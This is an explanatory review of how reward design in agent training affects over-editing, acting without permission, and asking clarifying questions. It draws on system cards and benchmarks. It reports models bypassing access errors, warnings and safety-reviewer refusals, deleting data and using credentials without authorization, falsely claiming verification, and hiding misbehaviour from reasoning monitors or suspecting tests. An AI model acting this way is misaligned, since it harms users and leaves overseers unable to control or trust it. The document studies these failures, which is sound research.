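| Which is more faithful to the original? | 96.9% | 89 of 100 pairs |

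If training pairs came from judgments like these, the reward would favor restraint. Zhu and colleagues' own run showed that preference training can teach restraint.

But the developers never said which repair they would rather receive. A developer could find a one-line fix easier to review and still choose a version that also handles missing values. The faithfulness question is nearly the same as which repair changed less, so the high agreement on it mainly confirms that the measure works. The ease-of-review result is more informative, because a longer repair could have been clearer.

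The study was also small, and the developers were acquaintances of the researchers. It used short functions with small injected bugs, half of which needed only a one-token correction, so there was rarely a good reason for a large edit. In a real project, the people reviewing a patch may want more than a minimal fix, as METR's staff did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches.

### The diff, the summary and the finished product

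What raters prefer may depend on which part of the work they see. A developer might read the diff, the line-by-line record of what changed. Another rater might see only the agent's closing summary, or try the finished program. For the date parser, the three views could look like this:

| Rater sees | One-line fix | 80-line rewrite | Partial fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | One changed line | 80 lines to check | A special case for one format |
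| Summary | "Fixed the leap-year bug" | The fix plus a list of improvements | "Fixed the leap-year bug" |
| Finished program | Both formats work | Both formats work | Works unless the rater tries a written-out date |

The rewrite's extra lines are a visible burden to a rater reading the diff, but they may look like added value in the summary. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 working repairs that contained very large excess edits, and it found that 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. "Added input validation" sounds like a benefit to someone who doesn't have to review the code. A summary is also short prose, much like a chat answer, so the preferences for padding and formatting that Soumik measured could apply to it fairly directly, though no experiment described here tests that.

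Raters who see only the finished product would miss most over-editing, because a one-line fix and a rewrite behave the same. They would be roughly neutral between the two, so training would get little signal to make edits smaller. They would also miss side effects outside the product, such as a deleted backup file. But they would see added features, such as plots or more polished reports, and might well like them. The model had added such features in 23.6% of the large repairs that GPT-5.5 labeled.

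A reference can help raters spot unrequested additions. In *LH-Bench* (2026), annotators compare two working interfaces that agents built from the same design, with a link to the original design. They would be able to see that an extra button wasn't in it. In *3D GameDev Arena*, by contrast, an extra feature could make the game look better.

Raters who see only part of an agent's work can also reward underreach. If the agent claims success in its summary and the rater doesn't try a written-out date, the partial fix looks as good as the complete repair. Raters who read only summaries might therefore favor the rewrite over the one-line fix and also miss that the partial fix is incomplete.

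To test this, researchers could show the same pairs of agent runs to three groups of developers, one for each view, and ask every group which result they would rather have. The researchers could then train copies of the same starting model, one on each group's choices, to see whether the differences are large enough to change how much an agent does.

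## Does training agents to persist lead them to act without permission?

OpenAI suspects that greater persistence made one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, more likely to act without its users' permission. That would make sense if training rewarded finished tasks and ignored side effects, but none of the evidence on agents acting without permission comes from an experiment that changed the reward. OpenAI's next, more capable flagship model overreached less.

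### Why an outcome reward could favor ignoring limits

Suppose an agent can't finish a task with the access it has because a file it needs is locked. It makes six attempts under GRPO. In three, it stops and reports the problem. In the other three, it bypasses the restriction, and two of those attempts finish the task. An outcome reward gives 1 to those two and 0 to the other four.

| Attempts | Finished | Not finished | Total advantage |
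|---|---|---|---|
| Three that stop and report | 0 | 3 (−0.71 each) | −2.12 |
| Three that go around the restriction | 2 (+1.41 each) | 1 (−0.71) | +2.12 |

This update makes the agent more likely to go around restrictions and less likely to report them, even if the user would have preferred a report.

The same can happen with actions the user has neither authorized nor forbidden. An agent that treats these actions as allowed has more ways to finish its task. If the reward ignores side effects, training favors this assumption whenever the extra options help the agent finish.

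Persistence is separate from overreach, since an agent can keep trying permitted approaches. But each new approach is another chance to act without permission. If that chance is 2% per approach, an agent that tries 10 approaches acts without permission in about 18% of tasks, and one that tries 50 does so in about 64%. Training an agent to persist could therefore increase overreach even if the agent became no more likely to overreach on any single approach.

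Penalizing unauthorized actions helps only if the scorer catches enough of them for the size of the penalty. In the example, going around the restriction works two times in three. If the scorer catches a quarter of these attempts and deducts 1 each time, going around still earns 0.42 on average, while stopping earns 0. The deduction would have to exceed 2.67 to make stopping the better choice, unless stopping also earned credit.

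### What OpenAI found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' safety testing, describes Sol as more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking or attempting actions nobody had requested.

To measure this, OpenAI took partly finished coding sessions from internal use and had both models write the next turn. A simulator with access to the code stood in for the real tools. A monitoring model then read each model's reasoning and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

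Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use. OpenAI calls the rates low. In a later comparison on other tasks, Sol's rate was 0.135%, or about one task in 740.

Because both models continued the same sessions, the increase can't come from users giving Sol harder or vaguer tasks. But level 3 covers false reporting as well as overreach. In one of OpenAI's three examples, Sol claimed to have verified an equation when it hadn't. In the other two, Sol clearly overreached. It deleted data on virtual machines that the user hadn't named in one, and used login credentials without permission in the other.

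OpenAI attributes such behavior in coding to the model's eagerness to finish, combined with a tendency to treat an action as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest effort settings, which are common in internal use. The effects could also be stronger when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) emphasized persistence.

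This explanation closely matches the proposed mechanism, but it is a developer's interpretation of its own model. The effect of the system prompt is also about how the model is used rather than how it was trained.

Another result in the card suggests that training may mainly restrain the side effects it covers, though one test is thin evidence for that. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting users' changes while also making them more autonomous. On a test of whether models avoid such overwriting, Sol scored only slightly below GPT-5.5, even though level-3 behavior in general had increased.

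### Have newer models become more or less likely to overreach?

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out two months later, Astra did better than Sol on most of the relevant tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or higher, simulated internal coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Levels 1 and 2, same tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
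| Tried to get around a refusal by a safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same, with a policy on when to get approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first row covers 54,218 tasks. Sol was flagged 73 times and Astra 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The third and fourth rows are more relevant to the mechanism because those tests begin just after the model hits a limit. Both tests used maximum reasoning effort, and OpenAI created them after Astra's training ended. The warnings test mostly involved low-stakes situations, so Sol's 64% is not a rate of serious harm.

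The workplace tests cover email, web browsing and sales software, so the improvement wasn't limited to coding. The approval policy cut Sol's rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's. Astra may have already learned much of the caution that the policy requires, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it trained the model to be careful with consequential actions.

One kind of overreach became more common with Astra, which received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one example, Astra used a service's credentials without permission while investigating duplicate notifications.

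Part of the overall decline may also reflect misbehavior that the monitor missed. The monitor relies on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehavior. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, but this can't account for suspicions that a model didn't write down.

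Anthropic's models have also improved, though less steadily. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. In June 2026, however, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment overall, and found that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. (Claude Fable 5 is the same model with stricter safeguards.)

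In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorized. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low for version 5.2, but that judgment is about overall risk, not how often the model overreaches.

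Overreach is much more common in some difficult tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times, and in nine of those runs Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so this result is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

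Similar behavior has occurred in more routine work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around limits on its access to data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026) of the report, the tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. The summary says Anthropic describes most cases as persistence, meaning that Claude went around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given.

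### What agents do when the request doesn't state the limits

The clearest evidence on how permissively agents read instructions comes from OverEager-Gen, Qu and colleagues' benchmark for overeager actions. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious trash and an old-looking file with the only copy of the project's production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the trash and leaves the credentials alone.

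Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 such tasks, identical except that one included text stating what the user had authorized. They ran both in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also run other companies' models. The table shows how often the agent did something out of scope.

| Model in Claude Code | Authorization stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
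| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With the statement in place, GLM-4.6 never overreached, so it was able to do these tasks within their limits. Without the statement, the agent had to rely on its defaults. It then treated an unmentioned action as allowed in about one task in six, but stayed in scope in the rest.

The effect is probably smaller across a wider range of tasks. Qu and colleagues hand-picked these 76 tasks, and when they also varied the wording, files and other features, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Results on this small set also varied between runs. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in a repeat.

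OverEager-Gen also tests the persistence mechanism only indirectly. The agent could finish every task without overreaching, so it had no obstacle to get around, and deleting the credentials did not help with the cleanup. If outcome rewards caused this behavior, the agent must have carried over a habit from tasks where broad action helped.

The UK AISI ran a similar comparison with Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that were hard to solve, and OpenAI includes the results in Astra's system card. Astra acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often reasoned about the scope before going beyond it, so the problem wasn't simply a failure to think about limits. It also considered that the exercise might be simulated, which may have made it less careful.

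Unclear instructions therefore explain a lot of overreach, and clearer ones prevent much of it. But unclear instructions don't explain why Sol overreached more than GPT-5.5 when both continued the same sessions, or why Sol tried to get around 64% of the warnings it encountered. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internals suggests that the model recognized some of its reckless actions as transgressions while taking them, so at least some cases weren't misunderstandings.

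Sometimes an agent's instructions are clear but wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. An agent that believes such instructions could cause harm without meaning to exceed its permission.

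### The same model in different software

The software that runs the model can matter more than the choice of model. In the full 500-scenario version of OverEager-Gen, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed the largest share of tasks, so its caution didn't seem to hurt task completion much.

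A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), put OpenHands at the other end of the ranking. It ran four agent programs with five models each and found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Here are both sets of results for Sonnet 4.6.

| Software running Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
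| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

SNARE was designed to provoke overreach. It drew on 1,000 harmless tasks covering 24 kinds of overreach and five ways of handling consent, one of which was not to mention it. Each pairing of software and model got 500 runs. Of these, 360 were divided equally among the kinds of overreach, 15 each, and a sampling program directed the other 140 toward the combinations that had triggered the most overreach so far. Before each run, the program also added one or two nudges toward overreach to the prompt or the files.

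The 19.51% therefore measures how often SNARE could elicit overreach, not how often overreach happens in normal use. The steering may not have raised the rate much, because it was no higher in the second half of the runs than in the first. The added nudges and SNARE's scoring could have raised it more. The scoring counts any unrequested creation or deletion of a file as overreach, even if the user would have accepted it.

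OverEager-Gen checks only for particular forbidden actions, so the other benchmark's broader scoring might explain some of OpenHands' jump from 1.1% to 42.8%. But the tasks and sampling also changed, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Neither benchmark shows which software is safest.

Software accounted for 56% of the explained variation in SNARE's rates, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for 23%. By contrast, changing the software made little difference to over-editing in the Microsoft study. This may be because the software controls which actions an agent can take without approval but has less influence on how the model writes a patch.

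OpenAI ran both Sol and Astra in its Codex software when it compared them on coding tasks, so differences in software are less of a concern in that comparison.

### Greater ability or different rewards?

The evidence doesn't show that overreach rises steadily with capability, though it might rise even if training stayed the same, because a more capable model can find more ways around a restriction. Astra is more capable than Sol but overreached less. In the workplace tests, the three GPT-5.6 models produced unintended outcomes at rates of 19.7% for Luna (the fastest and cheapest), 13.5% for Terra (mid-priced) and 18.8% for Sol.

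A model's ability may have more effect on how much harm each case does. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's concerns about Mythos Preview, points out that a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves and may choose methods that are harder for people to oversee. Mythos Preview could therefore be Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time and still carry the greatest alignment risk.

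The change from Sol to Astra comes closest to testing the reward's effect. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions during Astra's training, and it credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The decline in overreach fits the mechanism if the new grading covered more side effects. But so much changed at once that nobody outside the company can tell how much the grading contributed.

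Controlled experiments on code repair also support a causal role. Zhan and colleagues rewarded small models only for passing tests, and the models became less likely to leave correct programs unchanged. Adding correct programs to the training, with credit for small edits, reversed this. Stopping at a restriction is similar, because an outcome reward gives no credit for it even when stopping is right. But the analogy is limited, because these models only rewrote short programs in a single reply and had no files to delete or credentials to misuse.

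## Why do agents guess instead of asking?

Under an outcome reward, stopping to ask a question often earns an agent nothing, just like stopping at a restriction. Asking can earn a reward only if someone in the training episode answers and the episode then continues until the finished work is scored. Otherwise, guessing does at least as well. Researchers have trained small models to ask more by changing the episode and the reward, though mostly for question answering rather than for tasks that require an agent to act.

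A wrong guess often leads an agent to build something the user didn't ask for. But an agent that stops to ask about something the request already made clear has underreached.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the date parser accept dates with slashes, such as 03/04/2028. Of the users who make this request, 60% mean 3 April and 40% mean 4 March, and nothing in the project shows which one this user means. The agent can implement either reading. It earns a reward of 1 if the result matches what the user meant and 0 otherwise.

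| Episode | Guess 3 April | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| A user answers, and the question costs c | 0.6 | 1 − c |
| Nobody answers, and the question ends the episode | 0.6 | 0 |
| Nobody answers, but the agent can still guess afterward | 0.6 | 0.6 − c |

When the user answers, asking earns the agent more than guessing if c is below 0.4. When the question ends the episode, the agent earns nothing, while even the less likely guess would have earned 0.4. In the last case, asking never increases the reward, though it does no harm if it carries no penalty.

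Real replies don't always settle the matter. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right and q the chance that the reply resolves the ambiguity. If the agent falls back on its best guess when the reply doesn't help, asking earns q + (1 − q)p − c, which beats guessing when

$$c < q\,(1 - p)$$

If only half of the replies help, the largest penalty at which the agent should still ask about the slash date falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the agent's best guess is right 95% of the time, even a perfect reply raises the expected reward by only 0.05.

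Asking is also more valuable when a wrong guess does more harm. If a wrong guess destroyed data and scored −2 instead of 0, guessing would earn −0.2 on average, and asking would score higher as long as the penalty for asking was below 1.2. A reward that ignores side effects therefore undervalues questions most when a wrong guess would do the most damage.

Under GRPO, these differences shape what the model learns to do. Suppose five of six attempts guess, three of them correctly, and the sixth asks a question. If nobody answers, the attempt that asks scores 0 and gets an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong guess, while the five guesses average +0.2. If a user answers and asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the attempt that asks gets +0.54 and the guesses average −0.11. A correct guess still gets +0.76, so training favors asking here only because the wrong guesses lower the average for guessing.

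Many of the code-repair experiments described earlier had no user to ask, because the model wrote its repair in a single reply. Developers also tend to prefer clear tasks. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) describes how expert annotators scored the amount of information missing from each issue to build SWE-bench Verified. If developers filter training tasks in the same way, p is close to 1, and a question is worth little even when someone could answer it. There is no public figure for how many of the training episodes behind commercial agents include someone who could answer.

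### Preference labels that stop after one reply

Preference training can also lead agents to guess instead of asking, even without tests. A judge comparing a clarifying question with a direct answer may prefer the answer because it completes the task under at least one reading of the request, while the question leaves the task unfinished. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why chat models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request.

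They moved the judgment to later in the conversation. Several simulated users send the same request, each with a different answer in mind. If the model asks a question, each user replies, the model answers, and the label depends on how many users got the answer they wanted. If six of ten date parser users mean 3 April, the best direct answer satisfies six, while a good question can satisfy all ten. Ties go to the direct answer, which works like a very small penalty for asking.

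Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The table shows the F1 score between each system's answers and the answers its users expected. The last three columns are for versions that always ask a question before answering.

| Base model | Answers directly | Asks, trained by imitation | Asks, trained on single-turn preferences | Asks, trained on later outcomes |
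|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on later outcomes were clearly better at identifying useful questions. But these versions always ask, so comparing them doesn't test whether single-turn labels discourage asking.

Another version could choose between asking and answering. After training on later outcomes, the Llama 2 version asked a question on 56% of requests, up from 12%, but it had not learned to recognize which requests people consider ambiguous. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random.

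*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the choice of reward can reverse the ranking of two replies. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words with a particular library. In reply A, the model immediately writes code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. In reply B, the model first asks about the user's preferences.

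| Reward | Which reply scores higher? |
|---|---|
| An AI judge's rating of how helpful the reply is | A |
| Correctness of the code so far | Neither, both get 0 |
| Correctness, efficiency and engagement so far | B, slightly |
| The same measures after a simulated continuation | B, by a wide margin |

Reply A guesses and gets the code wrong, while reply B asks a question and has no code yet, so a reward for correctness scores both as equal failures. The helpfulness judge prefers reply A, the one that overreached.

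For the last reward, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The score is task success plus an engagement rating, minus up to 1 for the number of tokens the user has to read and write. That deduction corresponds to c. In simulated coding conversations, an 8B Llama model trained this way produced working code 13.0% of the time, up from 9.3%. Prompting the original model to ask questions raised the rate to 11.0%.

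### How often do models ask?

Wu and colleagues also measured how often models asked for clarification when given ambiguous and clear questions about short passages. CollabLLM had been trained only on coding conversations.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM (trained from Llama 3.1 8B) | 52.8% | 27.7% |

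The untrained models guessed on about five in six ambiguous questions. CollabLLM asked for clarification much more often, including on more than a quarter of the clear questions.

Some models ask for clarification at the wrong times. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial tables and let it either answer or ask for clarification. The model asked on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones. After it was trained to imitate about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, it never asked.

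Newer models ask more readily, at least on a test designed around clarification. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (*One More Turn, Less Regret*, 2026) gave 16 models and model settings ambiguous factual questions and let them ask up to five clarifying questions about each. Fourteen asked between one and just over two per question on average. K2-V2 almost never asked and identified the intended meaning only 39% of the time.

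Coding agents can fail more often when they have to guess at missing details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewrote real bug reports to leave out details such as error messages or the expected behavior. A coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% when it had to work from the shortened reports without asking questions.

Current coding agents can find out much of what a request leaves out when they have to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent starts with an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, and then builds the software without further contact. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, and its software passed every test on 67% of the tasks. Pass rates across the nine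 models ranged from 39% to 67%.

These results suggest that when strong agents guess, they often do so out of habit rather than because they can't ask. But the instructions told the agents to clarify important details, so the benchmark doesn't show how often they would have asked on their own. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also prompted their models to write questions. *ClarEval* (2026) tested 11 coding agents on ambiguous instructions and found that they often asked questions inefficiently. It is much less clear how often coding agents ask unprompted in ordinary work.

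### Does single-turn training make replies less useful?

A question is worth asking only if the agent uses the reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning on single attempts can weaken a model's ability to do this. They trained a 3B model on mathematics problems with one attempt per episode, then gave it five attempts at each problem, telling it only to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where all five attempts failed, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

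Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other researchers' models. The share of a model's answers that were distinct fell after single-turn reinforcement learning with each of four algorithms. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for one 32B model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5B model, but only from 57.6% to 51.7% for a 7B model.

One possible explanation for a model repeating an answer across attempts is that training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives each answer with a fixed probability, regardless of the conversation, the chance that two attempts match is the sum of the squared probabilities. For three answers at 50%, 30% and 20%, that chance is 38%. If training raises one answer to 90%, it is at least 81%.

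The remedy was to include the failed attempts and the request to try again in the training episodes. This improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. The models in these experiments were revising answers to math problems, and "try again" gives a model much less information than a reply to a specific question would. The experiments show that single-turn training can make a model worse at using later turns, but not that it makes a model ask less.

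### Why adding a user may not be enough

The calculation gives the value of asking, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn this only if it asks questions in some of its training attempts. Otherwise, it gets no evidence that asking works.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, ran into this with a simulated household robot. A user tells the robot to bring "the cup" when there are several, and the robot can ask yes-or-no questions about color, size and location. At each step the full reward is

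$$r = r_1\,[\text{success}] + r_2\,[\text{subgoal}] + r_3\,[\text{useful question}] - r_4\,[\text{over budget}] - r_5$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small charge for every step. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained the same model on three versions of the reward:

| Reward | Success in new rooms | Success on harder ambiguities | Questions asked, relative to the minimum needed |
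|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Subgoals, such as reaching the right cup | 34.9% | 16.5% | 2.9 to 3.8 times |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.5 to 2.6 times |

When rewarded only for success, the robot asked no questions, even though a user was available. Questions could still have helped, but to earn anything, the robot had to find the cups, ask about them, pick up the right one and deliver it, and it apparently never completed the whole sequence.

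Li, Wu and Meng found a milder version of this result. When they trained the 7B model on answer quality alone, with a simulated user available and no explicit penalty for asking, it asked for clarification on only 8.7% of ambiguous questions. The model never asked when this training began, after an imitation stage, so few of its attempts would have shown that a question could help.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of having a user who answers, which would require training the same model with the same reward twice, once with such a user and once without. The calculation's arithmetic is correct, but how much of real agents' guessing it explains is still an inference.

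### Rewarding good questions

One solution is to score the question itself. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this with a 7B model that handles tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. They generated about 25,000 conversations with ambiguous requests. One part of the reward was for writing out reasoning and a question in the required format, and the other was based on an AI judge's rating of the question's relevance, clarity and specificity. The reward gave no credit for completing the booking.

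With simulated users, the model's success rate still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. The average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, apparently because well-chosen early questions prevented longer detours. Preference optimization did almost as well, at 45.7%, using pairs of conversations in which asking led to success and not asking led to failure. Training on examples where asking makes the difference between success and failure may therefore matter more than using this reward. The training and test conversations came from the same collection of dialogues, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

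A more precise method is to reward a question for the information it obtains. Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model to estimate the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

$$\text{information gain} = \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{without reply})$$

If the reply raises the probability from 30% to 90%, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.10, and if the probability doesn't change, the gain is 0. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. If the agent asks "Could you provide more context?", the user just repeats the request. If it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the missing year.

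Information gain can reward only questions that the model actually asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus for deciding correctly when to ask. On an ambiguous query, asking earns 0.3 and not asking costs 0.3. On a clear query, asking costs 0.3 and not asking earns 0. Li, Wu and Meng removed each part in turn:

| Training reward | Answer quality (F1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
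| Answer quality, information gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer quality only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, and the information gain makes its questions more useful. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences in how often the model asked are large. The bonus also needs training queries already labeled as ambiguous or clear, and ordinary software tasks don't have those labels.

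InfoPO, a related method from 2026, doesn't need the correct answer to score a question. Li, Wu and Meng describe its reward as how much the user's reply changes what the agent would do next. This may be a weakness, because a misleading reply also changes what the agent does. InfoPO also scores questions with the model it is training, so the standard shifts as the model learns. When Li, Wu and Meng scored CIGAsk's questions with the model in training instead of a frozen copy, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607. That suggests a risk for InfoPO, but they didn't test it.

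For software tasks, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a separate 8B model to ask questions before a coding agent starts work. Their reward favors questions that a user could plausibly answer and that seek the kinds of information most closely linked to success, above all error messages. With this model's help, the coding agent resolved 36.8% of the incomplete issues, about the same as when GPT-5 wrote the questions, but the small model asked fewer questions per issue (3.0 versus 5.1).

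### When asking becomes a burden

But questions take up the user's time, and some training methods ignore this. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions. The format part of the reward gives full marks only if the model asks something. An agent can also ask for the wrong reasons, as Cursor's coding agent did when it learned to avoid penalties by asking questions.

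*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a penalty for each step, an agent could keep asking forever, because every reply makes a correct answer a little more likely. One option the paper describes is to multiply the final score by γⁿ, where n is the number of questions and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, asking one question that raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 1 gives an expected score of 0.9. A second question that adds nothing lowers that to 0.81.

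Even rewards that penalize unnecessary questions can encourage too many. Under CIGAsk's bonus, let b be the model's estimated probability that a query is ambiguous. Asking earns 0.3b − 0.3(1 − b) on average, and not asking earns −0.3b. Asking is better whenever b is above one-third, so the bonus can favor asking even when the query is probably clear. If not asking about a clear query also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one-half.

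This matters because only about 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same mix, the trained model asked for clarification on about 36% of all queries, including 14% that were ambiguous and 22% that were clear. Roughly three in five of its questions were therefore unnecessary. On two general trivia tests, however, it asked on fewer than 10% of queries.

RegretBench, a benchmark by Ta and colleagues, deducts points for such questions. An assistant gets 1 point for identifying the intended meaning, and loses points for every token it produces and for unhelpful or redundant questions. Regret is the gap between its score and that of a planning program that is given the possible meanings and the questions that would distinguish them. Normalized regret is 0 if the assistant did as well as the planner and 1 if it did no better than answering immediately.

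| Model | Intended meaning found | Questions per request | Score | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the intended meaning equally often, but the cost of Scout's extra questions offset nearly all the benefit of asking. Ta and colleagues present K2-Think V2 as an example of excessive questioning, but each of its questions cost more than ten times as much as Scout's, so much of its very poor score must come from long outputs. The ranking also depends on the price per token. Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be worth more when the stakes are high.

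More questions don't always improve the result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that coding performance often leveled off or fell as agents asked more questions, because the additional replies brought in irrelevant information. Ramrakhya and colleagues found the opposite with their robot, where each yes-or-no reply could rule out some of the objects. They trained versions that could ask the minimum number of questions, or one, two or four more, before being penalized. Versions with higher limits succeeded more often but also asked more questions per task. The researchers suggest that users could choose the balance they prefer between success and fewer questions. Developers can also adjust this balance with a prompt that tells the agent whether to ask.

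### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Nearly all of these methods train with simulated users, who are more helpful than many real ones. In CIGAsk, GPT-4o plays a user who knows exactly what the query means. The robot's simulated user answers three kinds of question with a yes or no. In SWE-Clar, a second model checks the simulated client's replies for accuracy before the agent sees them. In the calculation, q is close to 1, and the only penalty for asking is the one the developers set. An agent trained this way could learn to ask too readily when the real user is busy, unsure or away.

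RegretBench shows that asking can be less useful when the user gives contradictory answers. With a cooperative simulated user, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.1 questions per request and found the intended meaning 71% of the time. With a self-contradictory user, it asked 2.3 questions and succeeded 67% of the time. Its normalized regret was 1.00, meaning that asking had no overall benefit. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate barely changed, but it needed 2.5 questions instead of 1.6.

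The best evidence that the training carries over to people comes from Wu and colleagues, who had 201 online workers write documents with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. People spent the most time with the prompted model, and one user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

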